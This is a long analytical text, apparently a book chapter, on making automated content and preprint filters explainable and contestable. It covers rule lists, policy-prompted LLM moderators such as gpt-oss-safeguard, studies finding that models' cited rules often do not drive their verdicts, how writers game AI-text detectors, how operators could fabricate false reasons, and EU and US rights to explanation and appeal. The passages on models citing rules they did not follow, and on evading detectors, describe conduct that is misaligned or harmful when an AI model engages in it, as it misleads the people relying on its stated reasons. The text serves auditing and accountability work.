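A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a program tries in order until one applies. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that software learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida data, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant.

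Anyone who reads this model's list can see that it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences. The man's lawyer can object to that without running any tests, though the list doesn't make the decision fair. Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three answers.

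A points system is nearly as easy to read. One of Rudin's examples adds a point for each of four facts, such as two or more prior arrests, and subtracts a point if the person was at least 40 on release. A total of 1 means a 50% risk of arrest within three years, and a total of 2 means 73%. The model is a logistic regression whose weights are all 1 or −1, so a judge can calculate the score by hand.

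To find a good short model, the software minimises

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, the software adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the examples. Suppose a preprint server trained a rule list on 10,000 papers, and adding one more rule would prevent the wrongful rejection of 50 good papers from a small field. That rule would reduce the error by only half a percentage point, so the software would leave it out to keep the list short, and good papers by authors whose work is unusual would still be rejected.

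### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin argues that operators should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. If an explanation matched the opaque model perfectly, the operator could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that matches it 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

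She also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms her team tried on a fixed dataset performed within 1% of each other. The team gained more by interpreting the results, which helped them find mistakes in the data.

She suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well. She also proposes a milder rule, requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are. This requirement would be useful even for a spam filter, because an operator who says an opaque model is necessary would have to state how much accuracy it adds.

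Her claim about accuracy is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests. A manuscript doesn't come with features like these. Among the detectors of AI-written text described earlier, one that counted features of style did far worse than a neural network. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but says that making a model very small almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat. This loss matters a great deal for a filter without written criteria, because a readable model with too many terms, like Burrell's spam filter, doesn't give anyone a usable list.

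An imperfect explanation may also be good enough if its reader knows how imperfect it is. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) rebuild a model's predictions from the explanation alone and measure how well they match the model's own on new data. This exposes a bad explanation, but an average score doesn't tell a rejected author whether the explanation was right about her paper.

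An operator can also combine the two kinds of model. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) lets a readable tree of yes-or-no questions decide the cases it handles well and passes the rest to an opaque model. If the tree decided 7,000 of 10,000 submissions, an auditor could check the criteria for those by reading the tree, and would need samples and test inputs only for the other 3,000. But the opaque model gets the cases the tree handles badly, and these may well be the ones that authors dispute.

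*ACT* (2025) builds a decision tree for text, with plain-language questions that a language model answers. The tree is easy to follow, but if one of the questions is whether a manuscript addresses a real problem in its field, most of the judgment is in the model's answer.

### Giving a language model the policy

The people who label training examples for an ordinary classifier may follow a written policy, but the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025) and has to infer it from the labels. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models instead receive the policy with each item and produce a written chain of reasoning and a decision. The operator can change the policy without retraining, and anyone can download the models and test them.

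*CourtGuard* (2026) reproduces a policy written for one of these models. Each category has a code, a description of what violates it, and a list of what it allows. One category forbids declaring a treatment safe without stating uncertainty or advising the reader to see a professional, but allows general or educational information. A leaflet saying that ibuprofen is safe for most adults seems to fit both descriptions. An auditor can find this overlap by reading the policy, but the model still has to decide which description applies.

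Other systems produce a more structured answer. In *LPG* (2026), the model analyses the intent behind the text, selects the numbered policy items that seem relevant, assesses each one, and then outputs a verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small open model that can also take a custom policy and name the categories an item violates. An auditor can sort these decisions by policy item and find, for example, that one item accounts for most of the successful appeals.

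The written policy may still cover only part of the process. gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run. For a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, OpenAI therefore uses smaller classifiers to decide first which content the tool should assess, according to *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). An item they wrongly clear never reaches the model that reads the policy, so an auditor has to test the classifiers as well.

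### How accurately models apply a policy

OpenAI tested its models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was right under every one. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, Safety Reasoner 52.2%, and the open model OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from 32.5%. These scores understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. For example, if there were ten policies and mistakes were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would score about 46%.

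On an older set of moderation examples, the larger model's F1 score was 0.83. F1 combines precision P and recall R in a single number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

OpenAI cautions that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. An operator with that many labels may therefore have to give up some accuracy to get written criteria.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's categories, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 2.7% of 1,000 random posts unsafe. Google's Gemini 3.5, given the full policy, caught 67% of these, and 55% of its flags were right, for an F1 of 0.60. Bluesky's own moderation, which combines software and human moderators, made no wrong flags but caught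 only 12%, for an F1 of 0.22.

The gap in recall is large, but it comes from only about 27 unsafe posts. The labels also reflect how the researchers, who were not professional moderators, read the policy. Bluesky might reasonably prefer to miss more unsafe posts if that means almost never flagging an acceptable one.

Models did better when the researchers added detailed rules on what each label covered and which exceptions applied. They flagged roughly half as many posts, and F1 rose by up to 25%. But these rules came from Hive, the company whose software assigns some of Bluesky's labels, because Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use. An auditor who reads only an operator's public policy may likewise miss the rules that most affect what gets flagged.

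A model that has learned one list of criteria may also apply another badly. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on its own safety categories, had an F1 of 0.24 on the random posts when given Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model that Meta built it from scored 0.44. Shieldstral, a safety model designed to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts.

### Same policy, different decisions

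Two models can apply the same policy differently. Majumdar and colleagues compared Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, two models with downloadable weights, on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. The models usually chose the same label, but Gemma labeled some posts rude that Qwen labeled safe. In these cases, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions.

It was often unclear which model was right. Two of the researchers independently judged the models' disagreements, choosing one model, both or neither, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27). For posts that one model called rude and the other safe, they agreed on the better decision 40% of the time. Many of these posts would belong in the auditor's contestable class, even though the criteria are written down.

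An operator can therefore change its effective criteria by switching to another model, even if its written policy stays the same, so an auditor needs to record which model applied the policy. The auditor could also run several models on the same items and send the ones they disagree on to a human panel, though models that all agree may still share a mistake.

The policy had 177 rules, 71 of which neither model cited when explaining its decisions on the moderated posts. Some of those rules probably had no relevant posts in the sample. An auditor can check this by writing a test case for each uncited rule.

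### Whether the cited rule made the difference

A model may cite a rule correctly and still have reached its decision in some other way. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Verdict Without the Rule*. They gave five language models cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, each with its governing rule, and asked whether the conduct complied. They then kept the cases the same but deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another area, or changed "must" to "must not".

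Deleting the rule changed only 5.3% of verdicts, replacing it changed 8.2%, and reversing its obligations changed 7.0%. The four general-purpose models were right in 90–92% of cases with the correct rule, and removing it changed their accuracy by less than four percentage points. An operator who saw only the accuracy with the correct rule could easily conclude that the models were applying its rules.

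An unchanged verdict doesn't show that a model ignored the rules, because some violations are obvious without them. Most people can tell that a hospital has broken some rule if it posts patients' records online. The standard prompt also cut off each rule after 300 characters, so the decisive clause may sometimes have been missing. The models were also fairly small or old by the standards of late 2026.

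Sadhu and colleagues also looked at cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Replacing the rule with an unrelated one changed 73% to 100% of these verdicts. This confirms that the models can use a rule, but it is not surprising, because the researchers had selected cases that the model got wrong without the correct rule. On a separate set of questions about contracts, where the answer depended more directly on the wording, changing the rule altered 32% of one model's verdicts.

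Requiring the models to quote the most relevant clause before deciding made none of them significantly more accurate, and it made one 2.8 percentage points less accurate on the cases where changing the rule had made no difference. OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain language that does not reflect the policy the model was given.

An auditor can test a cited rule in the same way. Suppose a product-review site's policy requires reviewers to disclose free products, and the model cites that item against 100 reviews. She deletes the item and resubmits the reviews. If the model still flags 90, the item probably didn't decide most of those cases, although another item may forbid the same thing. To check, she can replace the requirement with explicit permission to omit the disclosure. If the model still flags reviews that break no other item, it is not following the written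 policy. She should also delete an irrelevant item as a control.

The best test cases are ones where the rule goes against what most people would expect. A forum might ban all links to preprints, for example, even excellent ones. A model that relies on a general sense of what is harmful would let those links through.

### Why some standards don't become checklists

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. The rule settles nearly everything in advance, so a camera can apply it, but it is too strict on an empty road and too lenient in fog. The standard can take the fog into account, but someone has to judge each case, and drivers can't be sure of the result beforehand.

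arXiv's moderators apply a standard close to "of interest to the discipline." A server could try to replace that standard with a checklist that requires a paper to cite five recent articles in its field, use the field's vocabulary and fit one category. A crank could easily meet the first two requirements, while the first paper to use the mathematics of black holes to model superconductors might fail the third. The server could add an exception for papers that join two fields, but it would then need to distinguish promising combinations from meaningless ones, which takes the judgment the checklist was meant to replace.

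Whether a paper is interesting also depends on things outside it. A result may interest nobody until an experiment makes it relevant, and may stop being interesting once someone posts a better proof. The same manuscript can therefore deserve different decisions in different years, but criteria based only on its text would give the same decision each time.

An operator can still turn parts of a standard into rules. For example, it can publish a rule that every work a paper cites must exist, acknowledge that the paper's interest to the field is a matter of judgment, and record which of the two led to each rejection. An auditor could then check the rejections made under the rule against it and give those based on judgment to a panel.

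Published precedents can make the remaining judgment more predictable. The operator describes past cases with the decisions and reasons, and an author can argue that her paper resembles one the server accepted. Majumdar and colleagues compare this approach to common law, which draws on earlier rulings, and written instructions to civil law, which emphasises codes. When they gave Gemini typical examples of past Bluesky decisions instead of the detailed policy, its F1 on random posts was 0.59 instead of 0.60, but labelling the whole collection of posts cost 2.7 times as much.

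When the researchers chose the past violations most similar to each new post as precedents, the models flagged too many posts. The examples of acceptable posts came from verified organisations such as news media and universities, so the precedents included many violations that resembled the new post but probably few acceptable posts that did. A useful collection of precedents needs to include close calls in which the operator allowed the post.

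An auditor can also compare written rules with the decisions moderators make. In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from Reddit and Lemmy, a similar network with public moderation logs, to pick which of a community's rules a moderator had applied to a comment. They suggest using such models to test whether stated and enforced policies match. If a model learned from the logs that moderators cite "be civil" against polite criticism of moderators, the written rule would be a poor guide to what moderators enforce. However, the method relies on the reasons moderators gave, which may not be their actual reasons.

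### Two forums' rules on AI-written text

A written rule can also depend on a filter whose own criteria are unwritten. In 2025 the forum LessWrong advised established users who wrote with AI to spend at least one minute per 50 words and to avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. Moderators had no way to verify the time spent. LessWrong later admitted that the style condition had amounted to a ban on AI writing, which it enforced "very inconsistently" on existing users.

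The forum's 2026 policy defines "LLM output" as text that a language model wrote, even if a person then edited it, or text that a person wrote and a model "substantially" edited. A footnote to "substantially" reads "We'll know it when we see it." Authors must put such text in a marked block. The policy allows light editing and research help from a model. The forum also automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its detector, and it announced that it would lower the threshold.

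The policy is about how a text was written, but a detector can only examine the finished text. Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models, asked about posts that he dictates, has Gemini turn into a draft in his style, and then edits. Read literally, the policy seemed to count these as LLM output. Moderators replied that the four posts he had linked were fine, and two of the moderators mentioned the detector, which scored all four at 0.0. The detector's score therefore helped determine what the written rule meant in this case.

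The replies also work as precedents. One moderator distinguished suggesting changes to a few scattered sentences from rewriting several sentences in a row. Another told Nanda he could link to the discussion in future posts. An author who finds these replies knows much more about the rule than one who reads only the policy.

Since July 3, 2026, the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has instead labelled posts automatically according to their scores from the AI detector Pangram. It had first asked authors to disclose AI writing themselves, but some disclosed uses that didn't matter while others understated how much a model had written. A post now gets either no label or one of three, from "Partly AI-written" to "~Entirely AI Written". The forum set the score cutoffs so that some posts containing a little AI text get no label.

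A wrong label does less damage than a wrong rejection. Authors can see their label by saving a draft before they publish, and they can ask the moderators to review it if they disagree. But neither forum's policy identifies which sentences or features raised an author's score. An author who wrote every word herself can be certain that the label is wrong and still have no criterion to cite.

### Meeting the criteria without deserving to pass

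The EA Forum's preview also lets someone revise an AI-written post until the label disappears, which is the kind of gaming that operators fear disclosure will allow.

Rudin replies that a system that people can game was probably badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness properly, people who try to raise their score will become better borrowers. The same is true of a rule that every reference must exist, since an author can meet it only by citing real work. The argument does not hold for a filter that counts how often a manuscript uses "the", because an author can change that count without improving the science, and the operator may have no better measure.

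Secrecy may not protect such a filter for long either. *J-Miner* (2026) extracts compact rules from trained classifiers whose weights are public, and warns that explicit rules could help adversaries probe the classifiers' decision boundaries. Outsiders with only query access can also learn much by trial and error.

Jagadeesan and colleagues used a mathematical model to study how writers respond to a detector of AI text. Each writer in the model chooses how much of the work to give to AI and how much to edit the result. The writer wants to produce good work while avoiding the effort of writing and editing and the penalty for getting caught.

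In this model, a detector can make writing worse even if it penalises a real fault. Suppose quality is a text's clarity minus 0.2 for each stock phrase. A writer's own draft has a clarity of 4 and no stock phrases. An AI draft has a clarity of 10 and ten stock phrases, and a half-and-half version has a clarity of 7 and five stock phrases. Without a detector, the writer submits the AI draft, which has a quality of 8. If the detector flags any text with more than five stock phrases, and she can't edit them out, she submits the half-and-half version, which has a quality of 6.

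Editing explains the earlier result that a detector can lead some writers to use more AI. Writers who are already removing the stock phrases lose less by relying on AI for what it does better. The theorems prove that such writers can exist, but not that they are common. The model also predicts that the telltale feature will become more frequent when AI arrives and less frequent once detectors target it. The researchers found this pattern in word frequencies in arXiv abstracts. So an operator who sees a telltale word disappear can't conclude that authors have stopped using AI.

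### What to publish and what to show only an auditor

The gaming objection applies to publishing criteria, and much less to showing them to an auditor who must keep them confidential. A preprint server could publish its policy, precedents and error rates, and give only the auditor the word weights, the exact threshold and the list of features that raise a score. It could use Cofone and Strandburg's conditions, described earlier, to decide which details to publish. If authors could use a detail to improve their result without improving their paper, the server has a reason to show it only to the auditor.

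With a policy-prompted filter, the auditor should compare the published policy with the full instructions the model receives. The instructions may include a rule to be stricter with new accounts, or definitions missing from the public version. She can run the same items under both versions and count how many decisions change. If 40 of 1,000 do, the operator has undisclosed criteria, and she can ask it to publish them or explain how authors would exploit them.

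## Giving rejected people reasons they can check, and a way to appeal

A rejected author usually has only one decision and whatever reason the operator chose to give for it. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove in *The Bouncer Problem* that she can't tell from these alone whether the reason is true. An auditor can check more, by querying the filter thousands of times or asking for its full instructions.

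### How a false reason passes every check

The name comes from a comparison with a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. He won't admit this, because it is illegal, so he might tell one woman that the club doesn't allow white shoes. She knows that her shoes are white and that he turned her away. Both facts fit the rule, and she doesn't know how he treats other people in white shoes.

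The proof needs only two features. Suppose the operator of a preprint server rejects every author who has no university email address and wants to hide this. It is willing to admit that it looks at whether an abstract is long or short. When a paper arrives, the operator takes three steps:

1. It applies the real rule and gets a decision.
2. It finds a rule that mentions only the abstract's length and gives the same decision for this paper.
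3. It sends the author the decision, with the invented rule as the reason.

Ana has a long abstract and no university address, so the operator rejects her paper. There are only four possible rules based on abstract length alone: accept everything, reject everything, reject long abstracts, or reject short ones. Two of these would reject Ana's paper. The operator picks one and tells her, "We reject long abstracts." An honest operator that really had this rule would have sent her the same message, so she can't tell from the message whether this operator uses the rule.

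More features don't help Ana. Every rule that avoids the hidden feature has an opposite that also avoids it and accepts whatever the rule rejects. Exactly one of the two rejects her paper, so half of these rules are consistent with her rejection, however many features there are.

Le Merrer and Trédan also show that an operator can produce believable false reasons automatically. Their program takes a decision tree, removes each question about a hidden feature, and keeps the branch the applicant followed. If a club hides its use of age and turns away people in disguise only when they are 60 or older, the program generates the reason "the club doesn't admit people in disguise" for a disguised 62-year-old.

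The proof shows that an operator could deceive people this way, not that any operator does. It assumes that the operator can invent a new rule for each person and that each person sees only one decision.

### What people can learn by comparing notices

Suppose Ana finds two other authors who used the same server:

| Author | Abstract | University address | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
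| Ana | Long | No | Rejected | We reject long abstracts |
| Ben | Short | No | Rejected | We reject short abstracts |
| Clara | Long | Yes | Accepted | None |

Ana and Ben can't prove anything by comparing their notices, even though the two look odd together, because both reasons would be true if the operator rejected every paper. Clara's acceptance, however, refutes Ana's reason. Le Merrer and Trédan use the term "incoherent pair" for two cases like Ana's and Clara's, which match on every feature the operator admits to using but got different decisions. Any filter that uses a hidden feature must produce at least one such pair, since otherwise the hidden feature would never change a decision.

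It can take many attempts to find two people who differ only in the features a bank wants to hide but get different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks to predict credit risk from data on 1,000 German bank customers. They assumed a bank would want to hide four features: employment, age, being a foreigner, and sex combined with marital status. They then swapped these values between customers and checked whether the predictions changed. Swapping all four changed 4.25% of predictions, and swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%.

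At those rates, a tester would need about 106 pairs for a 99% chance of exposing a network when swapping all four features, and about 1,700 when swapping only sex and marital status. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, which correspond to a 99.9% chance.) An auditor could test that many pairs, but a single bank customer could not. Le Merrer and Trédan also point out that an operator can block anyone who sends too many queries.

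Strong bias is easier to expose. Suppose everyone the filter accepts from the disadvantaged group would also have been accepted as a member of the other group. The chance that a pair is incoherent is then the gap between the acceptance rates of two otherwise identical groups. If the filter accepts 50% of one group and 40% of the other, one pair in ten exposes the bias, compared with only one in a hundred if the rates are 50% and 49%.

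Manuscripts are harder to compare than bank customers, because no two match on everything the operator admits to considering. The operator can always reply that Clara's paper was better in some other way. It can also word its reasons so that comparing two papers could never refute them. If it tells Ana that her abstract's length "contributed" to the decision, Clara's acceptance doesn't contradict that. But an honest account of a filter with thousands of small weights would read much the same, so recipients can't tell from such a notice whether the operator is honest.

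Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users pool what they observe, as researchers did when they ran 43 Uber accounts to study the company's pricing. To check a filter's reasons this way, rejected people would need to compare results with people the filter accepted, who have little incentive to take part.

If the operator tells Ana that a shorter abstract would have got her paper accepted, she can test this herself by shortening it and resubmitting. A second rejection would show that the reason was false, provided the operator hadn't changed the filter in the meantime. She can't test "we reject long abstracts" this way, because the operator may reject the shortened version for a different reason.

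### Fixing the evidence in advance

An auditor with inside access can compare the stated reason with what the filter does. But an operator that invents reasons could also give her a model that looks better than the one it used. To prevent this, the operator can commit to a version before using it to make decisions, by publishing a cryptographic hash. This is a short string calculated from the files that contain the model, the threshold and the program that writes the reasons. Nobody can practically construct different files with the same hash, so the auditor can later confirm that she has the version the operator committed to.

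The operator also needs to log every decision, with the input, the filter's version, the score, the reason given to the author and any change by a human reviewer. If the operator numbers the entries consecutively and sends each author a copy of hers, an author could expose a deleted or altered entry by producing the original.

The auditor then draws a random sample of rejections, confirms that the committed version gives the logged scores, and tests the reasons. For Ana's paper, the auditor would shorten the abstract and see whether the decision changed, then restore the abstract, add a university address and check again. If 5% of the reasons are false and she identifies every false reason she tests, a sample of 60 gives her about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

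A hash stops the operator from substituting another model after someone complains, but it doesn't make the filter fair or its reasons clear. Le Merrer and Trédan hope for something stronger, a cryptographic proof that comes with each explanation and that the recipient can verify without an auditor. In 2019 they knew of no such proofs adapted to explanations, though cloud customers can already use them to check that a provider still holds their data or has done a calculation correctly.

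### What a useful notice contains

Even an honest operator has to decide what to tell people. It can offer four kinds of information, and a filter without written criteria can't supply all of them:

| Information | Example from a preprint server | Can the filter supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data used | The software read the full text and your record, which shows two earlier rejections | Yes |
| Factors that counted | Your choice of common words lowered the score most | Only as an approximation or a very long list |
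| A change that would have altered the outcome | The paper would have passed without its third section | Yes, by testing altered versions |
| Ground for contesting | We post only work of interest to researchers in the field, and a moderator found no clear result | No, a person has to supply it |

The data used may be the most underrated item. If the server used data about another author with Ana's name, she can prove the mistake with a single document, without knowing anything about the model. The operator can list the data exactly even if nobody understands how the network combines them.

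The factors are less reliable, since attribution methods often disagree about the same decision. Operators that report them should name their method and use it for every case, so that they can't choose the most flattering explanation each time.

A statement about what would have changed the outcome can be true and still be useless. The invented spam filter gave an advertisement containing "free", "pills" and "unsubscribe" a score of 0.87, above its threshold of 0.8. Deleting "free" would lower the score to 0.73 and adding "meeting" would lower it to 0.65, so either change would get the advertisement through. The operator could truthfully tell the sender that adding "meeting" would have let the email through, but the lack of that word is no reason to call an email spam. A helpful notice suggests a change that would make the item more acceptable under the operator's policy. Finding such a change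 takes judgment about the policy, and there may not be one.

To contest a rejection, people need to know which standard their item supposedly failed to meet. An author who learns only that her paper scored 0.87 has nothing to dispute. If she learns that a moderator found no clear result, she can point to the theorem on page 4. The operator may well have such a standard, as arXiv does, even though the filter has no criteria, but someone has to read the paper and apply it. If a reviewer has read a flagged paper and can't name any standard that it fails, the operator has no good reason to reject it.

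### When the law requires an explanation

European data protection law comes closest to giving rejected people a right to the true reason. The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025) concerns an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The phone company refused her because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received showed that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment the phone company had acted on.

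CK could see that something was wrong because the information she was sent didn't fit the decision, but an operator trying to deceive her would have sent information that fit it.

The CJEU ruled that a rejected person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible, and the operator must provide an explanation however complex the system is. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Operators can find this out even for an opaque filter by testing altered inputs.

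The judgment gives people a weaker right to check the explanation. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose its formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, all calculated by the same rule, so that CK could compare them with her own. The EU court did not give CK a right to such a list. If an operator believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. A country can't make a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved.

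This gives the checking to someone who can do it. But an authority that receives only the documents an operator selects has the same problem as Ana, so it also needs logs and a version fixed in advance.

The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* describes the same court's 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, which held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judgment was about credit, but by the same logic, a rejection approved by an employee might still count as automated if the employee nearly always follows the filter's score.

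The Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) covers social networks and other services that host users' content. When a service removes or demotes a post for breaking the law or its terms, it must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must include the facts behind the decision, whether software played a part, which law or term the post broke and why, and how to appeal. The service must therefore give the user a ground to contest, which a filter can't produce alone. The Act doesn't require the service to disclose which factors produced a score or what change would have altered the outcome.

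Services don't have to give reasons for removing "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which covers much spam. Writing to every spammer would be pointless, but if a filter mistakes a small firm's honest advertisement for spam, the firm may also get no reason, because of the very classification it would want to dispute.

The Act also requires services, apart from most small ones, to report at least once a year on their moderation. The reports must cover the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools, and the number of complaints and reversals. All these duties have applied since February 2024.

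In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, the lender can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons, for example by comparing her with applicants who only just passed or with all applicants.

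The same score can produce different reasons for rejection, depending on which group the applicant is compared with. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 10 for the length of her credit history. Applicants who just passed average 15 for income and 22 for credit history, so compared with them, her main shortfall is credit history. All applicants together average 24 and 18, so compared with them, her main shortfall is income. An applicant who receives only one of these reasons may work on the wrong problem.

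The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, they can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk areas include employment and education, so an employer's résumé screener would usually qualify, but a spam filter or a preprint server's filter probably would not.

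The right to an explanation covers decisions based on a system's output, including those that are not fully automated. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that this right matters only where data protection law doesn't already provide one.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right in December 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, most of the Act, including the chapter that contains Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems in these areas as high-risk start only on 2 December 2027, a date that Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) confirms. An operator could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk under Article 86 until then. For now, a rejected job applicant would do better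 to rely on data protection law, if the decision was automated enough.

### Comparing ways to appeal

A reason is of little use if nobody has to listen to the reply. arXiv sets out its procedure in *Appealing a moderation decision*, and the Digital Services Act prescribes two others for online platforms, a complaint to the platform and a dispute before an outside body:

| | arXiv | Complaint to a platform | Outside dispute body |
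|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Appellate moderators | The platform, not by software alone | Independent certified body |
| Time | Usually within two weeks | No fixed limit, but without undue delay | 90 days, or up to 180 if highly complex |
| Explanation of the result | No detailed feedback | Reasoned decision | Decision sent to both sides |
| Further steps | None, except a rare review by a section chair | Outside body or court | Court |
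| Binding on the operator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Published results | No overturn rate | 30% of 165 million decisions reversed | 59% of 2,907 reviewed decisions overturned at Appeals Centre Europe |

arXiv asks a great deal of authors. An appeal must explain why the moderators should reconsider, describe the research in detail, and show how it fits the requested category. arXiv won't consider repeated requests that contain no new information. An author who has received no detailed reason has to guess which information would help, and if she guesses wrong, she normally gets no second appeal. In some cases arXiv won't consider an appeal at all until a journal has accepted the paper.

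A successful appeal may not fully repair the damage either. If arXiv posts a paper in the wrong category and moves it after an appeal, it doesn't announce the paper in the new category, so specialists who follow only the daily listings in their field will still miss it.

arXiv can reply that its moderators are volunteers, and that detailed feedback on every rejection would take time they don't have. A cheaper compromise would be a short list of grounds, such as "outside the subject area" or "cites works that do not exist", with one sentence about the paper. The moderator has presumably already formed this view, so writing it down shouldn't take long.

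A platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after its decision. Taking the dispute to an outside body is also free, or nearly free, for the user. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees, and if she loses, she normally doesn't have to repay the platform's costs. This gives platforms some reason to correct obvious mistakes before a dispute begins.

The outside bodies are independent but have much less power. Most of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions were the default decisions described earlier, in which nobody outside the platform examined whether the post broke a rule. Platforms can also ignore the result, so a user can win without getting her post back. The overturn rates in the table can't be used to rank the procedures, because they depend on who appeals and which cases the bodies can review.

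Any of these procedures could help more people if the operator looked for the cause of each mistake. For example, after restoring the Reddit comment that a bot removed because "entrenched" contains the letters "tren", the operator could search its log for other comments removed because of the same letters and restore those too. In the earlier example, in which only 60 of 294 wrongly flagged authors appealed, this could help many of the other 234.

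### What a human reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who sees only the filter's score can't correct its mistakes. Suppose the filter gives 0.85 to both a sound paper in an unusual style and a worthless one. She has to treat them alike, because she has no information that distinguishes them. If she is lenient and raises the rejection threshold to 0.9, she passes both.

A reviewer who reads the paper gets information that the filter may have missed or misjudged. In one month, the filter flagged 474 items, 294 of them wrongly. If a reviewer reads them all and judges 90% of each kind correctly, she clears about 265 of the wrongly flagged items and mistakenly clears 18 of the other 180. If she accepts the flag on a random half and judges the rest independently, she clears only about 132 of the wrongly flagged items. If she always accepts the flag, she clears none, but the operator can still claim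 that a human reviewed every rejection.

Adding an explanation to the score helps the reviewer only if the explanation is accurate. Otherwise she is in the same position as the woman outside the club. She may be worse off than with the score alone, because she could agree with a reason that is plausible but wrong.

Someone other than the person who made the original decision should handle the appeal. This reviewer needs the item, the operator's policy, any reply from the author, and enough time to read them. She should record her own decision before she sees the filter's score, because people's judgments tend to move towards a machine's suggestion.

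The Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. It doesn't specify what the staff must see or how long they must spend, so a platform could try to comply with a superficial review.

An auditor can test whether human review works by taking 50 items that an independent panel agreed were acceptable, marking them as flagged, and mixing them into the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers reject 40 of them, human review is correcting few wrong flags. She should also include some unacceptable items, because reviewers who clear everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The operator has to make sure that decisions on the planted items don't affect real authors.

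### Who answers for a mistake

Often a vendor supplies the filter, an operator uses it, and a reviewer makes the final decision, so each can blame the others. Suppose a university buys a detector that wrongly flags a student's essay as AI-written, and a lecturer fails the student because of the flag. The vendor points to its warning not to rely on the score alone, the university says the lecturer made the decision, and the lecturer says she followed the university's procedure.

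Laws also differ on who must explain a decision. In CK's case, the credit agency had to explain the score it calculated, although the phone company had refused her. The AI Act places the duty on the organisation that uses the system. Under the Digital Services Act, the platform must give its users a reason, even if another company built its filter.

It is simplest for the rejected person if the operator answers for the whole decision and settles with the vendor afterwards. She usually can't tell whether the model, the threshold or the review was at fault. The operator chose all three and can reverse the decision.

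An operator may be unable to explain a model it doesn't control, so it has reason to agree with the vendor on its obligations before buying. The contract can require the vendor to keep each version, announce updates, provide logs and let an auditor test the filter. A small forum may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, but it can still use the filter to choose which posts a person reads first, as long as it doesn't reject anything on the filter's score alone.

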